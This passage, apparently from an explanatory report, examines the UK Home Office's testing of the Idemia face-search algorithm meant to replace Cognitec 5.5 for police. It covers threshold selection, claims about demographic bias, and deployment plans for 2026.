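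The testers also found the ideal range of thresholds from the same scores they used to report perfect accuracy. New faces would probably narrow that range. A larger database probably would too, since 19 million photographs give many more chances for a wrong person to score above 3,051.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is too strong, because the laboratory found significant gaps at some thresholds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says more carefully that the algorithm has no significant demographic variation at some settings. It also says that police could change the settings later as a matter of operational policy. The pressure for more leads that led police chiefs to lower Cognitec's threshold could therefore affect the new algorithm's settings too, although its false positives would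 be spread more evenly across demographic groups.

In December 2025 the police were still using Cognitec 5.5. The Home Office planned to test Idemia in operation early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. It is unclear whether police had switched by late 2026. The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of face searches, with work due to start by the end of March 2026. Officers may eventually use the Idemia algorithm on their phones to identify people they stop, and a false positive would then affect the person stopped.
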